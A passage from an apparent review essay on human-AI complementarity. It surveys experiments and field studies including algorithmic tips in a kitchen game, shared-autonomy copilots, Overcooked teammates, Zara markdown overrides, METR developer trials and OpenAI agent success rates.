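Players learn these times only by assigning the jobs. The game is hard because giving an idle worker a job they are slow at can block a better plan a few steps later. The best possible time is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 without the chef.

To find a useful tip, the researchers first trained a program to play well. They also trained a model to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards. They then went through the recorded decisions of earlier players and estimated how much each possible tip would have helped:

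benefit of tip = average over games of Σ [Q(s, action under the tip) − Q(s, player's action)]

The sum includes every decision in a game. Where a tip doesn't apply, the two actions are the same, so the difference is zero. The algorithm combined related rules into short sentences and chose the sentence with the largest estimated benefit.

This formula would be exact if players reached the same situations with the tip as without it. But a tip can take them into unfamiliar situations, and the formula leaves out the mistakes they might make there, which is a mild form of the continuation error. The formula also assumes that everyone follows the tip.

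In the main experiment, which began in 2020, 1,317 people played three rounds with the full kitchen. Another 1,011 played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- The first group received no tip, except that all players in the longer version got the same tip for the two rounds with the chef.
- The second received the algorithm's tip, which was "chef should never plate" for the full kitchen and "server should cook twice" once the chef had gone.
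- The third received the tip that earlier players had most often chosen from a list. These were "strategically leave some workers idle" and "server should cook once".
- The fourth received a tip from a simpler algorithm, which looked for actions that were common in optimal play and ignored how much they mattered. These were "chef should chop once" and "sous-chef should plate twice".

The *Online Appendix* gives the average number of steps in the final round, as Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, in *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, report:

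| Tip | Full kitchen | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.86 | 37.82 |
| Algorithm's | 22.99 | 37.14 |
| Earlier players' | 24.06 | 37.62 |
| Simpler algorithm's | 24.04 | 38.37 |
| Best possible result | 20 | 34 |

The main paper gives 22.5 steps, not 22.99, for the algorithm's tip in the full kitchen. With either figure, players who received this tip were the fastest in both versions of the game. By the appendix's figures, the tip removed 23% of the gap between unaided players and the best possible result in the full kitchen, and 18% without the chef. The formula had predicted that the tip would save the average player about 2 steps, but it saved less than 1.

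The effect on some players was larger than the average. Without the chef, 19% of players given the algorithm's tip found an optimal strategy by the final round, compared with fewer than 1% in every other group. In the full kitchen, 35% of players given the tip found one, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

Bastani and colleagues excluded many people who started the game, including anyone who failed to finish a round within 45 steps. The results include only 51% of those who attempted the longer version. The exclusions may have affected the comparison, because a tip could change who finished in time.

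The study shows augmentation. Complementarity is impossible in this game because a program can play it optimally, but the method is meant for work that people will keep doing themselves.

### Why good advice can fail

The simpler algorithm's tip for the kitchen without a chef was correct, because the sous-chef plates twice in the optimal strategy. Yet players who received it did worse than those who received no tip. Bastani and colleagues think these players couldn't fit the advice into the rest of their plan. The tip concerned a job near the end of the game, while the bottleneck was cooking.

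The tip "server should cook twice" addresses the bottleneck, but it looked wrong to players because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and they had just learned in the full kitchen to keep the server away from cooking. Many ignored the tip at first, but this under-reliance shrank with experience, and the share who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Some players said afterwards that they had tried it only after their own approach had failed. The earlier players' tip, "server should cook once", was easier to accept but led players away from the optimal strategy.

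The players who received the algorithm's tip also learned things that weren't in it. Over the rounds, they became more likely than other groups to have the server chop only once, a part of the optimal strategy that no group had received as a tip. They also tended to have the sous-chef plate twice. Part of this may have been automatic, since a server who spends 24 steps cooking has less time to chop. But players who received the tip "sous-chef should plate twice" did not work out the rest of the strategy, so the choice of tip mattered. The researchers showed the tip in every round without the chef, so they did not test whether people would keep using the strategy without the tip.

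If under-reliance were the main problem, getting more people to follow the tip should have improved their results. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 1,496 new players in the version without the chef. During the first two rounds after the chef left, they encouraged some players to follow the algorithm's tip. The table compares the final round, when the encouragement had ended, with that of players who received only the tip:

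| Encouragement | Change in share following the tip | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for following the tip | +18% | 0.4 |
| Message that high-performing players followed it | +8% | −0.2 |
| Payment and message | +13% | 0.01 |

Only payment on its own produced a significant improvement, and that improvement was small. A fourth group, which the researchers introduced to the tip gradually, was not much more likely to follow it by the end. So following the tip was not enough by itself, because players also have to change the rest of their plan to benefit from it.

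Distrust of algorithms doesn't seem to explain why players ignored the tip. In the main experiment, they didn't know where it came from. In a pilot with 90 people, telling players that an AI had produced the tip made no significant difference to how often they followed it or how well they did, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group that small.

### Language models as assistants

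Language models can answer questions during a task, so a person who doesn't understand a piece of advice can ask how to use it. This could help with the problem the kitchen players had, but it could also increase over-reliance if the answers are persuasive and wrong.

*NiceWebRL* (2025), which introduces software for running experiments of this kind, includes a small trial. People moved around a grid world where objects could interact, without being told what the task was. They could ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant was Claude 3 Opus, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 2.0 Flash, with ten people per model. All three models are now far behind the best ones. Because everyone had an assistant, the trial can compare the models but can't show whether having an assistant helped.

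*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) has the opposite limitation. It compares language models with 360 people working alone, 120 on each of three multi-round tasks. The models made near-optimal decisions but learned differently from people. Testing complementarity would require a third group in which people and models worked together, and that group could outperform the models only slightly on these tasks.

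## Laboratory experiments: people and AI acting at the same time

Unlike the wildfire and kitchen players, someone landing a drone can't pause to think before each move, so an AI has to help while the person is acting. Researchers call this shared autonomy when both partners control the same machine. In other experiments, each partner controls a separate body in the same world.

### One lander, two pilots

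*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with side thrusters and a main engine. Two flags mark the site for the player, but the AI copilot doesn't receive its location.

The copilot learns by trial and error. It receives the lander's position and movement and the pilot's current command, and estimates the value Q of each of six possible actions. It receives a large reward when the lander reaches the right site, so it can learn what the pilot's commands indicate about the site's location.

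People steer by watching what their commands do. If the copilot always took the action it rated highest, pilots would lose this feedback and their commands would become less informative. The copilot therefore takes the acceptable action closest to the pilot's command. An action a is acceptable if

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − δ) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

where δ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Apart from the random boost, this is the test that the wildfire AI used to draw up its action sets, with δ in place of ε. In the wildfire game the person then chose from the list, but here the software chooses, because the pilot has no time to read one.

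Suppose the lander is falling fast and the pilot presses "left" with the main engine off. The copilot scores each action from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It gives the pilot's command 0.1, "left" with the engine on 0.8, and firing the engine without steering 1. With a tolerance of 0.6, an action must score at least 0.4. The copilot steers left and fires the engine, because this action scores high enough and keeps the pilot's steering.

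Reddy and colleagues first tested the method with simulated pilots. The copilot alone landed successfully 2.6% of the time and crashed 15.6% of the time.

| Simulated pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to change actions | 15% | 28.7% | 75% | 18.6% |
| Sometimes presses the wrong key | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Steers toward the site but never fires the main engine | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

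Every team succeeded more often than either partner alone. The third pilot could not land alone, but its steering helped the copilot find the landing site.

The copilot's weakness was mostly a lack of information. A program given the site's coordinates landed successfully 72% of the time and crashed 3% of the time, far better than any of the teams. If a pilot could enter the coordinates, it would be best to let the AI fly alone. The method is therefore most useful when people can't easily specify their goal in advance.

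Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people, who each played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. The researchers gave the lander sturdier legs because the original game was too hard for people. All 12 succeeded more often with the copilot than the copilot did alone, and as a group they succeeded significantly more often with it than without it.

However, all 12 teams crashed more often than the copilot did alone. A copilot that doesn't know where to land can avoid crashing by never attempting to land. In the simulations, 82% of the copilot's solo flights ended in neither a success nor a crash. Whether such a team shows complementarity depends on how much worse a crash is than a failure to land. Under the game's scoring, the team with the slow simulated pilot averaged 8, compared with −133 for that pilot alone and −151 for the copilot alone.

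The researchers also tested four people with a real drone. The pilot had to land it on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot received the pad's location but not which object to face. The pilot could see only through the drone's camera and rarely reached the pad alone. Pilots typically turned the camera first, then let the copilot fly to the pad. The teams again succeeded more often than either partner alone, and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because there were only four participants.

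### Later copilots

In a larger drone study, *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022), 28 people tried to land a drone on one of nine platforms. Their success rate rose from 51.4% alone to 98.2% with an assistant that had to infer which platform they wanted. The study did not test the assistant alone, but complementarity is very likely, because an assistant that landed perfectly on a random platform would choose the right one only a ninth of the time.

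Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to a remote-controlled robot arm in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*. Their copilot adds a small correction to each human command instead of choosing from a list. They trained it in simulation with a stand-in for the human that replayed commands from less than five minutes of real operation. The tasks were inserting a peg, fitting a gear and threading a nut, with gaps of less than a millimetre between the parts.

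In tests with 16 people, the copilot raised success rates and generally saved time, which shows augmentation. Complementarity is hard even to define here, because a copilot that only corrects human commands has no policy for working alone.

Sha and colleagues also found a case in simulation where the pair did worse than either partner alone. A program standing in for an expert completed 61% of the nut-threading task on average. Another type of copilot, trained on the same expert data, also completed 61% alone. When the simulated expert's commands guided this copilot, the pair completed only 28%. Threading a nut requires steady rotation around one axis, and a mixture of two good movements may not provide it.

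*SAPS* provides some of the best evidence of complementarity in shared control, because it reports all three scores with real people. The AI was a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. It works well in familiar scenes but often fails when objects are in unusual places. The researchers compared three ways of combining its commands with a person's:

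- With takeover, the person has full control whenever they touch the joystick.
- With equal blending, the arm follows the average of the two commands whenever the person touches the joystick.
- With agreement-based blending, the AI's share depends on how closely the two commands point in the same direction.

In all three, the AI has full control when the person gives no command. In the third, the AI's share is

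α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. If they point the same way, c is 1 and the AI gets 99.8% of the control. If they point in opposite directions, c is −1 and the AI gets 0.2%. At right angles, each partner gets half. Blending can therefore still steer the arm into an obstacle, but the person can escape by pulling straight back.

Fourteen people tried these methods on simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched the real arm through a webcam.

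| Who controls the arm | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Human alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% |

With the real arm, all three methods did significantly better than either partner alone, though people gave commands less than half the time. In simulation, only agreement-based blending was significantly better than the human alone. Equal blending probably failed there because one task required people to push steadily against the AI's movement, and averaging two opposite commands cancels them out.

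The advantage came from a different source than in Lunar Lander. The AI already had a written instruction, so the person helped mainly by bringing the arm back to a situation the AI could handle. The AI then completed precise movements that people found difficult to make while watching through a webcam.

Expert operators had less to gain. On ten altered tasks in simulation, the teams were faster than either an expert or the AI alone, but less reliable than the expert. The expert succeeded 98.8% of the time, the AI 15% and the teams between 92.6% and 97.4%. Successful attempts took the teams 11 to 13 seconds on average, compared with 46 for the expert and 31 for the AI.

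In another simulation, mistakes could carry over through a chain of five tasks. The AI alone completed 19 of 30 chains, and the team completed 23. An expert working alone completed none within the normal time limit and 14 when given three times as long. The person gave commands on 14% of the team's steps. The team's lead of four chains could easily be luck. The AI alone already completed 91% of the individual tasks, and an AI that strong leaves little room for a person to improve the result.

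People may not want help even when it improves their performance. One experienced operator with quadriplegia worked faster with *SAPS* and succeeded at least as often, but still preferred full control.

Other users may be unable to do some tasks without help. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable device that reads brain signals and an AI that infers what the user is trying to do. A participant with paralysis performed almost four times as well with the AI, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. The participant could move blocks with a robotic arm only with the AI's help.

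### Two cooks in one kitchen

When each partner controls a separate character, they can get in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Both act at every step.

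Developers often train game-playing AI through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself. This works well for competitive games, because an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a path that would earn 8 points if its partner responded perfectly, but the partner responds badly and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

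Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent with a behavioural clone. They took about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the games into two groups and built one clone from each group. The agent learned a best reply to the first clone by treating it as part of the environment. They then tested the agent in simulation with the second clone. Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the second clone. The agent trained with the first clone did considerably better with the second clone than the self-play agents did.

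The self-play agents had learned rigid strategies. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while their partner filled the bottom one. In another, their strategy relied on everyone walking around the kitchen in the same direction, and they kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. The agent trained with a clone used both pots and often adjusted its route.

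The researchers then paired 60 people with one of three agents. Two had trained only with other AI agents, and the third had trained with the clone. Teams with the third agent scored highest in three of the five kitchens and did about as well as the better of the other teams in the other two kitchens. The third agent's advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the clone couldn't do.

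An agent can also perform poorly if it relies too heavily on a clone. Carroll and colleagues built a planner on the assumption that its partner would behave exactly like the first clone. The planner did well when that assumption was true but got stuck in loops with the second clone.

### Why a solo score may not help

The usual test for complementarity doesn't work well in Overcooked, because two cooks can do more work than one. Suppose one cook could serve four soups alone and the other five. If they ignored each other and rarely collided, they might serve eight together, outperforming either cook alone without any real cooperation.

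In one of the five kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so both solo scores are zero. A team that served a single soup would therefore count as outperforming either partner.

Researchers usually compare different AI partners instead. This shows which AI is the better teammate, but not whether a mixed team is worth having. A more useful test would compare the mixed team with two people and with two copies of the AI, since all three teams have two members. It would show whether the mixed team would improve if a second person replaced the AI, or if a second copy of the AI replaced the person.

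Carroll and colleagues provide part of this comparison. In some kitchens, people paired with the agent trained with a clone scored higher than pairs of people. But in simulation, two self-play agents generally scored higher than an agent paired with a clone. The one exception was in a kitchen where the two cooks have different advantages. With the cooks in one of the two possible positions, the agent and clone scored higher than two self-play agents, apparently because the self-play agent had not learned the clone's role well.

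### Partners the AI has not met

An AI that works with the public will have partners whose habits it has never seen. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI handles such partners in a simulated physical world where two partners carry objects to a target area. One partner can move a small object alone, but moving a large one takes both. They have to coordinate the direction of their forces and turn objects to fit through narrow gaps.

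The method, called BASS, starts with more than 1,000 recordings of pairs of people. It creates new training examples by combining parts of different recordings in which one person moved in nearly the same way but the partner behaved differently. During the task, the AI generates several possible actions, predicts what its partner will do, and chooses the action that should bring the objects closest to the target.

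Kang and colleagues tested BASS with 32 people. Teams with BASS completed 65% of the task on average, compared with 39% when the AI only imitated the recordings. The imitating AI often held on to an object instead of handing it over, or collected small objects while its partner struggled with a large one. BASS made these mistakes less often but still failed to help when needed in 56% of cases, compared with 69% for the imitating AI.

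The benefit was much larger with people than with simulated partners. When the partner was an AI trained on recordings of different people, BASS raised completion only from 26% to 30%. In Overcooked, the human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Tests with simulated partners can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a method will help people.

An AI can also adapt by learning several styles of play and switching between them. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, train an Overcooked agent with two levels. The upper level selects a style based on the partner's behaviour over time, and the lower level chooses each action. The styles tend to merge into one without an added incentive, so the researchers reward the lower level for making each style's actions different from the agent's average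 behaviour. The agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar programs, a program trained to imitate human play, and real people.

Language models can reason about an unfamiliar partner, but they may take too long when the partner keeps moving. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes if-then rules before the game. One part of the rules predicts the partner's next action, and another chooses a response. After practice games, the model revises the rules that caused problems.

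The finished rules run without the language model, which cut response time by 97%. In one difficult kitchen, they scored about 118 points with unfamiliar AI partners, compared with 30 for a self-play agent. In a five-person pilot study, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, 2026) found that a similar approach can help a robot infer a person's private goal, though the partners took turns.

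### Replacing a human teammate

Even an AI that plays better than people can make a team worse. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, tested this with a cooperative game on the Nintendo Switch, in which players collect ingredients for a recipe. Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), an interview with Kogut, describes the design:

1. Each participant played four one-minute rounds alone, which gave the researchers a measure of individual skill.
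2. The researchers formed 110 two-person teams and put two teams in each room. All four players shared the screen and had to avoid bumping into each other.
3. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, chosen at random.
4. The teams played six more rounds.

Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the AI. If a team's score were the sum of its members' solo scores, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients and a person and the AI would collect 13.9, so replacing one person with the AI would raise the team's score by about 9%.

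Teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than unchanged teams in the first round after the replacement. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Over all six rounds, the replacement reduced a team's total by about three ingredients.

Poor coordination seems to explain much of the loss. People with an AI teammate were worse at anticipating the other players' movements and bumped into them more often, according to Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance*. The other team in the room also did worse, although its two human members had not changed. It contributed as much to the overall decline as the team with the AI did.

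Motivation may also have played a part. In surveys, 84% of participants preferred a human teammate, even though a better team score meant a higher bonus. Participants also reported less trust and effort after the AI joined.

Any new teammate could disrupt a team's habits, so the researchers also gave some teams a new human member. According to Harvard Business Review, only the arrival of an AI disrupted the neighbouring team as well. However, the experiment used the game's standard AI, which wasn't trained with a model of human players, so a more adaptable AI might have caused fewer collisions. The gap had also closed by the last round, so mixed teams might have pulled ahead in a longer experiment.

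The losses occurred mainly in low- and medium-skilled teams. Highly skilled players collected slightly more ingredients after an AI joined them, even though they were closer to its skill level and so had less to gain from it. Columbia Business School suggests that their established routines made it easier to adjust to the new teammate.

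## Field evidence: people working with algorithms on the job

People who use an algorithm at work for months have time to learn how it behaves, whereas the Mario players had only six one-minute rounds. Their employers often keep records of what the software recommended, what the person did and how it turned out. Comparing the recommendations that people overrode with the ones they accepted can be misleading, because people tend to override when they think a case is unusual, so the two groups of cases differ from the start.

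### Selective overriding

Suppose software recommends how much of each product a shop should order. For eight products in ten, the manager accepts the recommendation and the order earns $10. A local festival is about to change demand for the other two. The recommended order would earn only $2 on each of these, but the manager knows about the festival and places a different order, which earns $5. In the records, accepted orders earned $10 each and overridden ones earned $5, so overriding seems to halve the profit even though each override added $3.

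Comparing overridden orders with ordinary ones can also make bad overrides look good. If the manager overrides only on best-sellers, and earns $15 per order where the recommended order would have earned $20, each override loses $5. The overridden orders still earn more than the ordinary ones, which earn $10.

Let Y(h) be the profit if the human's choice goes ahead and Y(a) the profit if the algorithm's does. The gap in the records is

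E[Y(h) | overridden] − E[Y(a) | accepted] = E[Y(h) − Y(a) | overridden] + {E[Y(a) | overridden] − E[Y(a) | accepted]}

The first term on the right is the effect of overriding. The part in braces is the difference there would have been between the two groups of cases if the algorithm had decided them all. In the festival example, the sum is 3 + (2 − 10) = −5. Collecting more records doesn't help, because no record shows what the algorithm's choice would have earned in an overridden case.

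Random assignment solves this problem. The shop could toss a coin for each product to decide whether the manager may override the software. Products for which overrides are not allowed would earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = $8.40 on average, and the others would earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = $9. The difference of 60 cents is V(team) − V(AI). Dividing it by the share of orders that the manager overrides, 20%, gives the $3 gain per override. To measure V(human), the shop would need a third group of products that the manager orders without the software.

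When decisions come in a series, random assignment should cover the whole series. If a shop chose at random each week whether to allow overrides, the software would sometimes have to work with stock left by the previous week's override. Assigning each product or store to one group for a whole season avoids this but leaves fewer independent comparisons.

### Stock and markdowns

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha measured how override rights affected profit at a car-parts retailer. Merchants could override a data-driven tool's stocking decisions, in case they had information the tool lacked. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profit. The merchants and the tool together therefore earned less than the tool would have alone, so the team did not achieve complementarity, regardless of what the merchants would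 have earned without the tool.

Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is likely because past sales are a poor guide to future demand for a growing product, while a merchant may know why demand is rising. A company could therefore allow overrides only on growing products. It would need a new trial to confirm that this rule does better than the tool alone, and a comparison with unaided merchants to show that the combination outperforms both.

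Clearance sales involve a longer series of linked decisions. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines markdowns at the fashion retailer Zara, where one manager per country sets hundreds of prices a week for 10 to 12 weeks. Prices can't go back up during the sale, and if two groups of similar products reach the same price, they have to share a price until the end. A hasty markdown therefore limits the manager's choices in every later week.

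Zara's software forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, but managers make the final decision. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. This is evidence of augmentation because the system was compared with the managers' old way of setting prices.

After the wider launch, managers followed the software less than Zara had expected. These are their decisions in the winter 2010 sale:

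| Type of country | Followed the recommendation | Set a lower price | Set a higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara owns the stores | 61.0% | 22.6% | 16.4% |
| Franchise | 46.4% | 38.5% | 15.1% |

If adherence were independent from week to week, a manager who followed 61% of recommendations would follow ten in a row only 0.7% of the time. The software replanned each week, but standard planning methods choose today's price as if all later prices will also be optimal. This can produce the continuation error when a manager is likely to cut the price next week anyway.

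Before Zara had the software, managers usually cut a price because the stock looked unlikely to sell out before the end of the sale, or because they wanted to merge two price groups and have fewer decisions to make. Both habits persisted. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that a product group needed to sell out raised the chance of a deviation by about 0.9 percentage points. Leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue, but unsold clothes are easier to notice than lost revenue. The software already had the stock and sales figures, so these deviations don't seem to come from private information.

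In 2011, Zara began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of the initial stock's full-price value, which had no clear effect on adherence. In 2012, it added each manager's figure from the previous year, and adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

The second change raised adherence most, by about 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Adherence fell by about 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme even when nothing has changed.

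Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but other things may have changed in that time. Managers could override the software throughout, so the study has no results for the algorithm alone and can't show how much revenue the deviations cost. Higher adherence isn't always better. If Zara's managers had an advantage on some products, as the car-parts merchants did, following every recommendation would have removed it.

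### Developers with and without AI

Software development is also a long series of decisions. A programmer fixing a bug chooses which files to read, what to change and when to stop testing, and each change has to work with the ones made before it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helped experienced developers work faster. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

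The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

Developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed. If they could tell when it would save time, having that choice would not have slowed them down, so the slowdown suggests that they often misjudged this. Some may also have accepted a slower method because it took less effort, which the trial didn't measure. Such misjudgments are hard to notice from experience, because a developer rarely does the same task both with and without AI.

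METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out many steps on their own. METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
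| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The follow-up suggests that AI had started to save time, but both of its intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

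Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. Across all ten, AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

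Time was also harder to measure, because developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI.

Both trials test for augmentation by comparing tasks where developers could use AI with tasks where they couldn't. Neither trial included a condition in which AI did the tasks alone.

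### People, agents and teams on the same tasks

Some 2026 studies do measure what agents achieve alone. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tests them on office tasks that involve many files, some of which depend on others. Twenty experts, who could use agents as assistants, scored significantly higher than the autonomous agents at every level of difficulty. The paper calls the experts' score the "human baseline", but it is a score for the team. V(human) is therefore unknown, whereas most field studies leave out V(AI). Without V(human), the results can't show whether the agents improved the experts' scores.

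*AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) goes further, concluding from a data-science competition that people and AI together outperform either alone. In the successful entries, agents loaded data and wrote routine code, while people decided which models to compare and how to interpret the results. But entrants chose how to work, as in freestyle chess, so the best teams may have done well because their people were unusually good.

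*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) uses a more controlled design, in which a person and an AI agent each control a character in a maze. The team succeeds when either character reaches the target, and aims to do so in as few turns as possible. At each step, the agent can move its own character, tell the person to move, or hand the decision to the person. The researchers vary how much closer one character starts to the target than the other, so they know in advance how useful the person can be.

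They also measure what the agent can do alone, because the amount of human involvement can be misleading. An agent may hand over half its turns because the person is closer to the target, which would be good teamwork, or because it can't find its own way through the maze, which would only show that the agent is weak.

Adding collaborators can also make a team perform worse when nothing coordinates their work. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) found this in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, after running 1,482 sessions in which simulated people and AI agents worked together on data-analysis tasks. Results improved when the team had a shared memory and certain actions needed a particular member's approval, especially in teams of three. Real people might coordinate better than simulated ones without these measures, or might approve actions less carefully.

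### Uneven ability

An agent can be good at one part of a job and poor at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own use of coding agents, estimates how often the agents complete research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

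Success also depended on how long the task would take a person:

| Time a person would need | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of this increase may come from better delegation. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate could rise as researchers learn what agents do well, even if the agents stay the same. It could also stay flat while agents improve, if researchers give them harder tasks. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in ability.

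To see why uneven ability leaves room for complementarity, we can extend the hiker example to a job with several steps, all of which must succeed. The human succeeds at step i with probability hᵢ and the AI with probability aᵢ. If the partners don't affect each other's chances and the better one takes each step, then

V(team) = product over all steps of max{hᵢ, aᵢ}

V(team) / V(AI) = product of hᵢ / aᵢ over the steps where the human is better

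The team outperforms both partners if each is better at some step. As a rough illustration, suppose a job has two steps, the agent succeeds at them 79% and 25% of the time (OpenAI's figures), and a hypothetical human succeeds at each 70% of the time. The human alone would complete the job 49% of the time.

| Agent's success at each step | Agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 79% and 25% | 19.8% | 55.3% |
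| 95% and 25% | 23.8% | 66.5% |
| 95% and 65% | 61.8% | 66.5% |
| 95% and 75% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

When the agent improves at the step it already does well, the team's lead over the agent alone grows from 35.5 to 42.7 percentage points. The lead shrinks only when the agent improves at its weak step, and disappears once the agent is better than the human at both steps. An agent's average ability can therefore rise for years before an improvement at its weak step can make the human unnecessary.

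The team only achieves these results if someone knows which partner is better at each step. That takes attention, which is becoming scarce as people use more agents. At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent eight hours checking that output would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

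A missed error can also spread. The Rundown AI describes how OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 after a sign error undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

OpenAI's success rates count only tasks that agents completed without human help, so they don't show how many more tasks people and agents completed together, or whether researchers did better with agents than without them.

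### How long software's centaur period could last

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared software engineering with chess. He said that 15 to 20 years earlier, a person checking a chess engine's output could beat a person or an engine playing alone, but that engines no longer need this help. He said software is now in its own "centaur phase", which could increase demand for engineers but "may be very brief", according to Briefly's *Anthropic's CEO says we're in the 'centaur phase' of software engineering*.

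Recent progress gives some support to this prediction. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

People may also be losing their advantage in ideas. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and said humans came up with the ideas they discussed for the GPT-6 Astra model. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

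The best argument against the comparison with chess is that a chess engine has everything it needs to choose a move: the board shows the full state, the rules define winning, and the result affects nobody outside the game. At work, a person may have information that the AI lacks, know better what the organisation wants, and be responsible for what happens. Making the AI more skilful doesn't automatically give it that information, understanding or responsibility.

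The car-parts trial supports the point about information if the merchants did better on growing products because of what they knew. But if that knowledge comes from conversations with garages, the company could record them and give them to the software. Garber and colleagues' theorem implies that a partner who knows everything the other knows, and reasons perfectly, can decide just as well alone. A person's information advantage therefore lasts only while sharing the information is harder than letting the person decide.

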